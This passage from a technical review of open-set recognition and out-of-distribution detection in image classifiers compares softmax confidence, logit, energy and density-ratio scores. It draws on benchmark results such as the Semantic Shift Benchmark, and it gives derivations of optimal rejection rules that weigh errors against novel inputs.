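They complained more broadly that papers on open-set methods often left out closed-set accuracy. Many also used their own learning-rate schedules, larger networks or new augmentations. Readers therefore could not tell whether the new method or the better classifier had produced the gain.

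### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

The older tests are small, and it is often unclear what counts as a new class. Suppose a classifier has learned "Labrador" and "British Shorthair" and then receives a photo of a poodle. The poodle is novel if the classes are breeds but not if they are dogs and cats, and two examples aren't enough to tell which is meant. In one version of CIFAR+10, the known classes are aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks, and the unseen ones may include bees and babies. A network could separate these by background or texture without recognising the objects.

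Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB) from collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and from ImageNet. In each of the first three, the classes are varieties of one kind of thing, so training on 100 bird species gives a network good evidence that the classes are species. The team graded the unseen classes by their similarity to the known ones.

- For birds, they described each species by how often its photographs show each of 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The hard unseen species are those whose attributes most closely match some known species.
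- For aircraft, a hard unseen class is a different variant from a known family, such as the Airbus A330-300 when the A330-200 is known. An easy one comes from a manufacturer with no known classes.
- For cars, a hard class may differ from a known one only in its year. An easy class has the same make but is a different model.
- For ImageNet, they used the tree that organises its categories. They added up the number of steps from each candidate class to all 1000 known classes, then took 1000 classes with small totals as the hard set and 1000 with large totals as the easy set.

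The aircraft and bird collections also have a medium grade, which the tests combine with the hard one. Training on the three specialised collections started from a network pre-trained without labels on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, the usual choice, because ImageNet contains some of the same classes.

The table compares the maximum logit of a plain classifier with ARPL. It omits ARPL+CS, which needed too much compute to run at this scale. The figures for cars come from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a colleague.

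| Collection | Maximum logit, easy / hard | ARPL, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.883 / 0.793 | 0.835 / 0.755 |
| Aircraft | 0.907 / 0.823 | 0.870 / 0.777 |
| Cars | 0.940 / 0.822 | 0.948 / 0.836 |
| ImageNet | 0.787 / 0.728 | 0.793 / 0.740 |

The plain classifier leads by about four points on birds and aircraft and trails by about one on cars and ImageNet. Closed-set accuracy was nearly equal on birds, cars and ImageNet, so better classification doesn't explain the differences there. How close the unseen classes are to the known ones matters far more than how many there are. Moving from the easy to the hard ImageNet classes lowers both methods' scores by 5 to 6 points, while increasing the number of randomly chosen unseen classes from 1000 to 10,000 lowers scores by about 0.6.

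Vaze and colleagues concluded cautiously that they had "insufficient evidence to reject our titular question", meaning that they had not found a case where a good closed-set classifier clearly fell short for open-set recognition. That is weaker than showing that nothing else can help. They also limited the claim to new classes. A strong CIFAR-100 classifier with the maximum logit detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.832, against 0.757 for Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on extra images from outside the known classes. On random noise, however, Outlier Exposure reached 0.957 and the maximum logit 0.789. They took this as a sign that detecting new classes and detecting other changes in the data may need different solutions.

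### What a single score saves

MSP and the maximum logit can be computed from a classifier's ordinary output, so a team can add a rejector to a classifier already in use without a second model, stored training features or any change to training. ARPL+CS took 7.5 hours to train on each TinyImageNet split, compared with 2.5 for the plain network. On the benchmark's larger images, it could process only two at a time on the graphics card that Vaze and colleagues used for most of their experiments. When they moved it to four larger cards, it trained for a week and did slightly worse than ARPL without the confusing samples. A plain score also benefits from general advances in image recognition, which researchers work on far more than open-set methods.

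Training without novel data also avoids the risk that data from the wrong source will make detection worse. Outlier Exposure is nearly perfect on the small standard benchmarks. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, Wang and colleagues found that its average AUROC with MSP across six novel datasets was 0.986, compared with 0.934 for ordinary training. But on the easy bird classes of the SSB, it lowered the AUROC of the maximum logit from 0.883 to 0.792 when the extra images were of places, and to 0.752 when they came from a large general collection. On ImageNet, photographs of places helped a little. Wang and colleagues explain that the extra images used with small benchmarks resemble the test images, and that it is hard to find extra images covering everything a large classifier might be shown.

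Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, found a similar limit on ImageNet. Most methods handled outside classes they had seen in training but did poorly on classes that were new at test time. However, training on outside classes improved almost every score they tried, so their results do not wholly favour the plain classifier.

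Researchers often fit a detector on half of a novel dataset and test it on the other half. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, also tested detectors on a novel dataset that was not used for fitting. For ImageNet classifiers, a score that needs no novel data had an AUROC of 0.891. A linear detector fitted to the network's features reached 0.989 in the usual test and 0.917 on the unseen dataset, so about three quarters of the gain had come from recognising the particular dataset. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, the unfitted score had an AUROC of 0.808. The fitted detector reached 0.945 in the usual test but only 0.747 on the unseen dataset, which is worse than no fitting. Tuning a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no such harm. These results support designers who do without novel data, but they don't support MSP in particular, because the unfitted score measures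 distances between features.

Relying on one confidence score also has a drawback, because MSP and the maximum logit have different strengths. The maximum logit usually detects unseen classes slightly better. But when Vaze and colleagues used a measure that also requires the right label for known inputs, MSP scored higher on their simplest TinyImageNet network, 0.514 to 0.507. On the bird and ImageNet classes of the SSB, Wang and colleagues found the two within 0.002 of each other.

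### Results on current networks

Recent work on much stronger networks gives the plain scores some support. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests MSP as a baseline on ImageNet classifiers built from two pre-trained networks, CLIP and DINOv2. MSP's average AUROC on four sets of novel images was 0.820 for the classifier with 79.4 per cent accuracy and 0.873 for the one with 86.0 per cent. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for video, where a system learns each action from only a few clips. The plain softmax baseline was competitive, and the system with equal or better closed-set accuracy was consistently better at detecting unknown actions.

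*Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) shows how well MSP can work on good features, using a frozen copy of the large DINOv3 network and training only a final layer. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of ID images, MSP accepts 3.7 per cent of CIFAR-100 images after ordinary training and 1.6 per cent after a better method of training that layer. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, MSP still accepts 28 per cent of house-number images after ordinary training and 18 per cent after the better method. As with the earlier vision transformer, these results may overstate how well the classifier detects novel images, because DINOv3's very large pre-training collection probably included many images like the "novel" ones.

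MSP also does well when the system has to reject both errors and novel inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, compared 19 scores on a mixture of ImageNet test images and novel images, using a transformer classifier. With near novel images, MSP had the lowest AURC, 0.241, compared with 0.303 for the maximum logit. With far novel images, it came second, at 0.098 compared with 0.093 for the best score. Li, Sha and colleagues call MSP "a strong single-score baseline", though several other scores beat it on CIFAR-100 with far novel images.

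For novelty detection alone, the ranking of the plain scores varies with the network. In an ImageNet test in *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), MSP has an average AUROC of 0.759 on near novel images and the maximum logit has 0.720, whereas the maximum logit does better on the small benchmarks. GEN, which also uses only the classifier's outputs, reaches 0.794 on near images and 0.919 on far images, where MSP has 0.867.

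*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest recent test for this position. It uses 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show something outside its 1000 classes, such as a fish of an unlisted species that someone had labelled "electric ray". Since these images went through the same selection as the rest of ImageNet, a detector can't rely on a difference in photographic style. The table gives closed-set accuracy and AUROC for eight networks, with the best of 21 scores in the last column.

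| Network | Accuracy | MSP | Maximum logit | Best of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.9% | 0.718 | 0.718 | 0.742 |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2% | 0.717 | 0.708 | 0.779 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.728 | 0.803 |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 0.755 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| DINOv2-g | 89.1% | 0.757 | 0.773 | 0.775 |
| DINOv3-7B | 90.1% | 0.753 | 0.794 | 0.810 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3% | 0.735 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
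| EVA-02-L | 91.5% | 0.744 | 0.720 | 0.842 |

For the two DINO networks, which stay frozen beneath a simple final layer, the maximum logit comes within two points of the best score, so more complex scores add little, as Vaze and colleagues would predict. However, EVA-02 is the most accurate network in the table and ResNet50 the least, yet EVA-02's maximum logit is only 0.002 better than ResNet50's, while its best available score is 0.100 better. Choosing the best of 21 scores after seeing the results exaggerates this gap only slightly, because all four versions of the Mahalanobis distance reach at least 0.833 on EVA-02. The stronger network did contain better information about novelty, but neither its top probability nor its largest logit captured most of it.

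## The case for a separate novelty score

EVA-02's features contained information about novelty that was absent from its confidence scores. Researchers who favour a separate novelty score explain that a classifier's probabilities describe the choice among the known classes and leave out the chance that the input belongs to none of them. Narasimhan and colleagues prove this for open-set recognition.

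### What a perfect classifier leaves out

Suppose there are L classes and the training data omit class L. Let P_te(y | x) be the true probability of class y among all L classes, and let u(x) = P_te(L | x) be the probability that the input belongs to the unseen one. The training data contain only inputs from the other classes, so for a known class y even a perfect classifier learns the rescaled probability described earlier:

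P_in(y | x) = P_te(y | x) / (1 − u(x)).

The division affects all known classes equally, so it preserves their order and the classifier's answer, but it removes u(x). Narasimhan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs and ten classes, nine of them known. After rescaling, both inputs have the same probabilities over the nine known classes, but their probabilities of belonging to the tenth are very different. A perfect classifier gives both inputs the same output, so no score computed from that output can show which is more likely to be novel.

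The best rejector depends on exactly this missing quantity. With π as the share of inputs from known classes, Bayes' rule gives

p_in(x) = p_te(x) · (1 − u(x)) / π and p_out(x) = p_te(x) · u(x) / (1 − π),

and dividing one by the other gives

p_in(x) / p_out(x) = [(1 − u(x)) / u(x)] · [(1 − π) / π].

The last factor is the same for every input and the first falls as u(x) rises. The density-ratio rule therefore becomes

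reject x if u(x) > t.

The threshold t depends on π and on the losses assigned to the two errors. If rejecting a known input and accepting a novel one are equally bad, t is one half, so the system rejects inputs that are more likely than not to be novel. If the designer instead gives equal weight to the two error rates, t equals 1 − π. If 5 per cent of inputs are novel, the system then rejects any input with u(x) above 0.05. The same algebra covers several unseen classes if u(x) is their total probability.

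In the earlier example, the known classes are always equally likely, so each has probability (1 − u(x)) / (L − 1), which rescaling turns into 1 / (L − 1). With nine known classes, m(x) is therefore 1/9 for every input. All inputs tie under MSP, so its AUROC is 0.5, while u(x) ranks them as well as any score can.

Narasimhan and colleagues then prove that for any fixed MSP threshold there is a distribution on which MSP makes the wrong decision about every input. If the threshold is above 1 / (L − 1), MSP rejects everything, and the proof makes the unseen class so rare that the best rejector accepts everything. If the threshold is lower, MSP accepts everything, and the proof makes the unseen class almost certain. (The published proof swaps "accept" and "reject" for both rules, but the conclusion holds.)

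The proof is less damaging to MSP than it sounds. It assumes that u(x) is the same at every input, so p_in and p_out are identical and no score could tell novel inputs from known ones. MSP and the best rejector differ only in their thresholds. The example in which u(x) varies is more serious, because there MSP ranks inputs wrongly. But that example requires known classes that nobody can tell apart, so the classifier's accuracy would be no better than chance. Vaze and colleagues argue that novelty detection improves with closed-set accuracy, so they would also expect such a classifier to detect novelty badly.

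### A threshold that moves with the input

Narasimhan and colleagues also call the best open-set rule the "precise opposite" of MSP. Their argument starts from the rule u(x) ≥ t, which is equivalent to 1 / (1 − u(x)) ≥ 1 / (1 − t). Let a(x) be the largest P_te(y | x) among the known classes, before rescaling. Multiplying both sides by a(x) turns the left side into m(x), so the rule becomes

reject x if m(x) ≥ a(x) / (1 − t).

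This is the limit mentioned earlier, which varies because it contains a(x). The table applies the rule with t = 0.5 to four photographs with invented probabilities. The second and third are the likely meerkat and the blurred ape from earlier.

| Photograph | Ape / bear / meerkat | m(x) | Limit | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape | 0.97 / 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.94 | accept |
| Meerkat that looks like an ape | 0.30 / 0.02 / 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.60 | reject |
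| Blurred ape | 0.55 / 0.40 / 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.10 | accept |
| Meerkat that looks like neither | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.44 | reject |

The best rule and MSP both accept the photograph with the highest m(x) and reject the one with the lowest. They disagree only about the middle two. MSP correctly orders three of the four pairs that match an ape with a meerkat. So "opposite" refers to the direction of the inequality, not to how the rules rank the inputs.

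Since m(x) = a(x) / (1 − u(x)), MSP ranks inputs backwards only when the probably novel ones are also much more likely to belong to one known class than to any other. This happens when the unseen class resembles a single known class. Narasimhan and colleagues simulate such a case with four classes, one of them unseen, that form round clouds of points in a plane. The novel points get clearly higher top probabilities than the known ones, and higher maximum logits too. When the unseen class lies between the known classes, as in one version of the earlier one-dimensional example, MSP ranks inputs perfectly. MSP therefore has no theoretical guarantee, and only experiments can show how often it fails on real images.

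### What novelty scores do to error detection

Zhu and colleagues measured how selective classification changes when a score made for novelty replaces MSP for both tasks. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ran each experiment three times, and tested how well each method separated correct answers from wrong ones on ordinary test images. The novelty methods helped to detect novel inputs. The table shows how well they detected errors, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The first three columns of figures give AUROC, and the last gives AURC, where lower is better.

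| Method | ResNet-110 | WideResNet | DenseNet | AURC, ResNet-110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.862 | 0.089 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.103 |
| LogitNorm | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.781 | 0.118 |
| Maximum logit | 0.777 | 0.856 | 0.791 | 0.125 |
| Energy | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.780 | 0.129 |
| ReAct | 0.749 | 0.854 | 0.681 | 0.128 |
| ODIN | 0.690 | 0.810 | 0.757 | 0.168 |

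None of the six novelty methods beat MSP with any of the three networks on either dataset. Outlier Exposure came closest, scoring 0.9309 against MSP's 0.9314 with the WideResNet on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet with a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50.

The loss is easiest to explain for the maximum logit and energy. The energy score, written so that a high value means a familiar input, is

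E(x) = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class gives

maximum logit = log(MSP) + E(x).

Suppose one photograph has logits of 5.0 for "ape" and 4.8 for "bear", and another has 2.5 and 0.3. The first shows strong signs of both animals, so it is familiar but ambiguous, with an MSP of 0.55. The second shows weaker signs of one animal and has an MSP of 0.90. The maximum logit is higher for the first photograph (5.0 against 2.5), and so is the energy score (5.6 against 2.6). That ranking is sensible for novelty detection, but the first photograph is much more likely to get a wrong label.

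Energy can be a more misleading measure of confidence than the maximum logit. If the top logit stays at 5.0 and the runner-up rises from 0 to 4.8, the answer becomes far less certain. MSP falls from 0.99 to 0.55, the maximum logit doesn't change, and energy rises from 5.0 to 5.6. This matches the order of the three scores on every network in the table. ReAct caps unusually large values in the network's features and then computes energy, so it has the same weakness. Its results vary more across networks.

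ODIN also starts from the softmax, but it first divides the logits by a large constant T. For large T, the top probability is approximately

1/K + (maximum logit − average logit) / (K · T),

so the score ranks inputs by how far the top logit stands above the average of all the logits. With 100 classes, raising the runner-up's logit by 1 changes that average by only 0.01, so a close rival barely affects the score. ODIN also adjusts the image slightly to raise the probability of the predicted class, whether or not the prediction is right. The table shows the two steps only in combination, so it's unclear how much each one contributes.

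LogitNorm and Outlier Exposure change the training instead. LogitNorm scales each vector of logits to a fixed length during training, so the network can't reduce its loss by making all its logits larger. In ordinary training, that growth probably happens most on inputs whose class is already clear, which would help give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Outlier Exposure adds a loss term that trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on images from outside them. Zhu and colleagues compare this to training the network to tell ID images from outliers, and they argue that it brings the confidence of correct and wrong answers closer together. For instance, the network may become less confident about a clear image of an ape that resembles some of the outlier images, even though "ape" is right.

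Outlier Exposure lost the least of the six, perhaps because it still scores inputs with MSP. Both training methods also lowered the ResNet-110's accuracy, from 73.3 per cent to 71.7 with LogitNorm and 71.2 with Outlier Exposure, so part of their higher AURC comes from additional mistakes.

These results are a reason to keep MSP, but they don't rule out adding a second score for novelty. The maximum logit, energy, ReAct and ODIN all work on an already trained classifier, so a system can use MSP to detect errors and energy to detect novelty, computing both from the same logits, without getting worse at detecting errors. LogitNorm and Outlier Exposure don't allow this because they change the network that MSP is computed from.

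Novelty detection can be improved without this damage, though. Zhu and colleagues also trained networks to find "flat minima", settings of the weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. On the ResNet-110, this raised MSP's AUROC for errors from 0.849 to 0.874 and accuracy from 73.3 to 75.6 per cent, and they report that the method also detects novel inputs well. This result supports those who argue for a single strong classifier.

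Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, ran a similar test on medical images, where a rejected case would go to a doctor. They compared nine confidence scores on six datasets, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans, abdominal CT slices and photographs of the retina. One score, DUQ, measures an input's distance from the centre of each class in the network's features and had earlier done well at detecting novel inputs. Others came from ensembles and from Bayesian methods, which average over many plausible versions of a network. None of the scores consistently beat the softmax baseline at separating right answers from wrong ones.

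Bernhardt and colleagues judged the scores by AUROC because a risk-coverage curve also rewards an ensemble for its higher accuracy. Jaeger and colleagues would count that accuracy in the ensemble's favour. The study covers only errors on the kinds of image the classifier was trained for. It shows that being good at detecting novelty doesn't make a score good at detecting errors, but it can't show how MSP would handle a scan of the wrong organ.

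### Features the classifier never needed

A separate score can still fail if it relies on the same network. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is usually the case. Logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is about which known label to choose, and feature-based scores measure how far its internal representation of an input lies from those of the training inputs. Neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution. Training also rewards the network only for separating the known classes from each other, not for learning what would separate novel inputs from known ones.

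In one experiment, a network learned to sort CIFAR-10 images into aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy, and was then tested on images of dogs. Telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average after allowing for how the features normally vary, had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, where 0.5 is chance. The network's high closed-set accuracy did not produce good open-set detection.

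Li, Lu and colleagues tested how far this extends to larger networks by building an "oracle", a linear detector trained on an ImageNet classifier's features to tell familiar images from novel ones. They measured its error on held-out images. No real system has labelled examples of the novelty it will meet, so they treat the oracle's error as the minimum for any method that uses those features. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set of images from outside the 1000 classes, this error was still above 5 per cent for the largest network, a version of DINOv2 pre-trained on images from across the internet. The minimum is only approximate, because a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

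Existing methods were well above the floor, and much of the gap comes from features that vary between images for reasons unrelated to novelty. When Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in the feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those directions required the novel images, and the choice didn't transfer between datasets. For one vision transformer, the directions that worked best on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on photographs of textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

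One objection to logit scores is that doubt about an image's label differs from doubt about whether it comes from the same source as the training data. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label fits. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other ID images, although they come from the same collection as the training data. Logit scores had an AUROC of about 0.6 when the task was to separate only these images from ImageNet-OOD. The opposite error is also common. With thresholds that accept 95 per cent of ID images, logit scores accepted on average more than 60 per cent of novel images across 14 networks. Every logit score performed at about chance level on the "striped" category of textures.

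They report similar failures for text. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96 per cent accurate on its own data, but it accepted more than 92 per cent of the inputs from each of two other collections. This evidence is weaker for novelty in the narrow sense because one of the collections, SNLI, uses the same three labels as the training data. The model can therefore answer SNLI's questions correctly, and accepting them may be right.

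Bayesian methods and ensembles measure uncertainty about the network itself, which should be greater far from the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that these methods do not escape the problem, because this uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows. With unlimited ID data it would vanish, while novel inputs would be as common as before. They fitted a Bayesian final layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, it got worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

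This critique counts against relying on one strong classifier alone, but it applies equally to any second score computed from that classifier's features. Li, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that MSP remains competitive on current benchmarks and that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection. Their results are compatible with the correlation Vaze and colleagues found, because networks can keep improving while still missing information the task requires. If the critique is right, a novelty score is most valuable when it draws on something other than the classifier's own training.

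### Estimating the ratio

In theory, the best novelty score is the density ratio, or equivalently u(x). The main objection is that nobody can compute it, because p_out is unknown and even p_in is hard to estimate for images, which have thousands of pixels.

A generative model, which learns to produce examples like its training data, can estimate p_in. Li, Lu and colleagues show that a better estimate does not necessarily improve detection. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and novel inputs follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. The true p_in ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A model that wrongly centres the ID inputs at a very large negative number ranks smaller values as more familiar than larger ones. This matches the ranking by the true density ratio, so the model's AUROC is 0.921, the best possible.

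The same thing happens with real features. Li, Lu and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each ImageNet class in a network's feature space, then deliberately made the fit worse in steps, and detection of novel images improved at every step. For a family of generative models trained on photographs of faces, a better fit didn't reliably improve detection of CIFAR-10 images, and a modern diffusion model failed badly as a detector.

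*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that density estimation is not fundamentally flawed. But its guarantee covers only uniformly distributed novel inputs, and those in the example with centres at 0 and 2 aren't uniform, so the two papers don't contradict each other. They disagree about the prospects of finding a representation that meets this condition.

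The other reply is to skip the densities and estimate the ratio directly, using a sample of outliers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation* (2022) trains an ordinary two-class classifier, a discriminator, to tell ID inputs from outliers. If it receives equal numbers of each, the best possible discriminator gives the probability

d(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x)),

and therefore

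d(x) / (1 − d(x)) = p_in(x) / p_out(x).

If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, an output of 0.9 means that the input is nine times as dense among ID inputs as among outliers. Unequal numbers multiply the estimated ratio by a constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Learning the ratio is often much easier than modelling both densities, because whatever the two distributions have in common cancels out. In the example with centres at 0 and 2, the logarithm of the ratio is 2 − 2x, so the discriminator has to learn only a straight line.

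*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that several methods that train on unlabelled outliers have the same ideal solution as this discriminator, so they differ mainly in how close they get to it. It also shows that scoring by p_in alone is equivalent to using a perfect discriminator between ID inputs and uniform noise, which looks nothing like a photograph.

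Narasimhan and colleagues train their discriminator on a mixture of ID and novel inputs collected in use, as Blanchard and colleagues proposed. The discriminator then estimates p_mix(x) / p_in(x), where p_mix is the density of the mixture. That is enough for ranking, but weighing novelty against the risk of an error requires the value of the ratio itself, which takes one more step:

p_out(x) / p_in(x) = [p_mix(x) / p_in(x) − π_mix] / (1 − π_mix),

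where π_mix is the share of ID inputs in the mixture. To estimate that share, they use inputs that are certain not to be novel. Where p_out is zero, p_mix(x) / p_in(x) equals π_mix exactly. In practice they use randomly chosen ID images. If novel inputs sometimes look like these images, the estimated share comes out too high.

The correction also magnifies measurement errors when novel inputs are rare. With π_mix = 0.9, it divides by 0.1, which makes every error in the measured p_mix / p_in ten times larger. A measured ratio of 1.4 gives p_out / p_in = 5, while 1.3 gives 4.

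Discriminators improve novelty detection. Narasimhan and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 with CIFAR-100 as the known classes and gave some methods an unlabelled mixture of half CIFAR-100 images and half random web images. The table gives AUROC for detecting four kinds of novel image. The discriminator row uses the training loss that Bitterwolf and colleagues studied.

| Score | House numbers | Places | Textures | Resized scenes |
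|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.629 | 0.602 | 0.579 | 0.494 |
| Maximum logit | 0.682 | 0.649 | 0.634 | 0.564 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.699 | 0.725 | 0.873 | 0.998 |
| Discriminator | 0.770 | 0.709 | 0.888 | 0.998 |

The discriminator beat both plain scores on all four sets, but by very different amounts. It was nearly perfect on the resized scenes and only moderately good on photographs of places and house numbers. Results can vary even more for methods that don't use outlier data. One rejector that added a measure of unusual features to MSP reached 0.963 on house numbers but 0.432, worse than chance, on textures. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that their rejectors are only as good as the estimate of the ratio.

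The outliers used in training have to resemble the novel inputs that arrive later. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class. Lee and Kang's finding that fitted detectors often learn to recognise a particular dataset is consistent with this.

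Outlier data can also harm the classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary training, training a CIFAR-10 network with Outlier Exposure improved its detection of most kinds of new class but lowered its accuracy on ordinary test images. Accuracy on altered images of familiar classes fell by more than 10 per cent, because the network had learned to be uncertain about a large range of unfamiliar images. A discriminator in a separate network avoids this problem because it leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. If its outliers were badly chosen, it may reject the wrong inputs, but the labels of those it accepts will be as accurate as before.

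## The case for combining the two scores

A system with a classifier and a separate discriminator estimates both the top-class probability and the density ratio for every input, but it has to make a single decision to accept or reject. It could reject whenever either estimate falls below its threshold, as Dubuisson and Masson's system did in 1993. Researchers who favour combining the scores argue that two independent thresholds are not the best choice, because an input can be both slightly ambiguous and slightly unfamiliar, and the two risks add up. They also derive how much weight each score should have.

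### The joint rule

Narasimhan and colleagues put a cost on each thing that can go wrong and minimise

(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(h(x) is wrong and x is accepted) + c_in · P_in(x is rejected) + c_out · P_out(x is accepted).

The cost c_in applies to rejecting an ID input, whether or not the classifier would have been right about it. The cost c_out applies to accepting a novel input, and 1 − c_in − c_out is the cost of accepting a wrong answer on an ID input. Rejecting a novel input costs nothing. Each cost multiplies a rate measured within one population, either ID or novel inputs, so the costs also have to reflect how common novel inputs are. If accepting a novel input is as bad as accepting a wrong answer on an ID input, and one input in ten is novel, c_out should be one ninth of the cost of a wrong answer.

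As with Chow's rule, the best decision can be found one input at a time. Accepting x adds (1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x) to the total, and rejecting it adds c_in · p_in(x). Dividing both by p_in(x) gives the joint rule:

reject x if (1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − m(x)) + c_out · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c_in.

Where p_in(x) is zero, the system always rejects. Both earlier rules are special cases. If c_out = 0, the novelty term disappears and the system follows Chow's rule, rejecting when 1 − m(x) > c_in / (1 − c_in). Setting c_in = 1/6 gives the rejection cost of 0.2 used earlier. If c_in + c_out = 1, ordinary errors have zero weight and the system follows the density-ratio rule, rejecting when p_in(x) / p_out(x) < (1 − c_in) / c_in. Setting c_in = π gives the threshold derived earlier.

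The table applies the joint rule to the four photographs from the previous section, assuming that half of all inputs are novel. The penalties are c_in = 0.1, c_out = 0.3, and 0.6 for an error, so the system rejects a photograph when its total is above 0.1.

| Photograph | Error term | Novelty term | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear ape | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.02 | accept |
| Meerkat that looks like an ape | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 | reject |
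| Blurred ape | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.27 | reject |
| Meerkat that looks like neither | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.72 | reject |

The system rejects the meerkat that looks like an ape because it is novel and the blurred ape because it is ambiguous. It can also reject an input when neither term is large enough alone. With m(x) = 0.9 and p_out(x) / p_in(x) = 0.2, each term is 0.06 and the total is 0.12, so the system rejects the input. Applying a threshold of 0.1 to each term separately would accept it.

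### One score when all mistakes cost the same

Many users care only whether an answer is right. For them, an accepted novel input is simply one more wrong answer, and a rejection costs the same whatever the input. Let

r(x) = (1 − π) · p_out(x) / (π · p_in(x)),

which is the number of novel inputs for every ID input at x. The probability that x is ID is then 1 / (1 + r(x)). The classifier can be right only if x is ID, so its answer is right with probability

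m(x) / (1 + r(x)).

If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system should reject when this probability is below 1 − c. This is Chow's rule applied to the whole mixture of inputs instead of the ID inputs alone. The earlier argument about swapping accepted and rejected inputs also applies here, so the same score gives the fewest wrong answers for any limit on the total number of rejections.

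In open-set recognition, this score is the top probability among the known classes before rescaling. The four photographs score 0.97, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.22, with both apes above both meerkats. MSP, by contrast, ranked the meerkat that looks like an ape above the blurred ape.

The scores below are for the example of two classes on a line, with novel inputs uniform between −10 and 10 and π = 0.5.

| x | m(x) | p_in(x) / p_out(x) | m(x) / (1 + r(x)) |
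|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 2.46 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 3.99 | 0.80 |
| 5 | almost 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The joint score is low both between the classes and beyond them. If a rejection is half as bad as a wrong answer, the system accepts inputs with |x| between about 0.45 and 3.66. It rejects 10 per cent of ID inputs and 68 per cent of novel ones. Of its answers, 26.9 per cent are wrong, compared with 51 per cent without any rejection.

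Most of this gain comes from the density ratio. A threshold on the ratio alone that rejects the same share of all inputs, 39 per cent, leaves 27.1 per cent of the answers wrong. A threshold on m(x) alone leaves 64 per cent wrong, because it rejects the wrong inputs. The classifier errs on only 2.3 per cent of ID inputs here, so the confidence score can add little. Combining the scores helps most when ordinary errors and novel inputs are both common among the answers the system would otherwise give.

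Unlike the separate scores, the joint score has the drawback that its ranking of inputs depends on the share π. In pure novelty detection, π affects only the threshold. If 99 per cent of inputs are ID instead of half, the joint score rises from 0.04 to 0.81 at x = 5 and from 0.26 to 0.50 at x = 0. The order of the two inputs reverses because novel inputs are now so rare that ambiguity is the greater risk.

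The cost of rejecting a novel input matters too. In their 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues set three costs next to the ordinary loss for a wrong label: ε₁ for rejecting an ID input, ε₂ for accepting a novel one and ε₃ for rejecting a novel one. With a loss of 1 for a wrong label, the best rule is

reject x if 1 − m(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · r(x) > ε₁.

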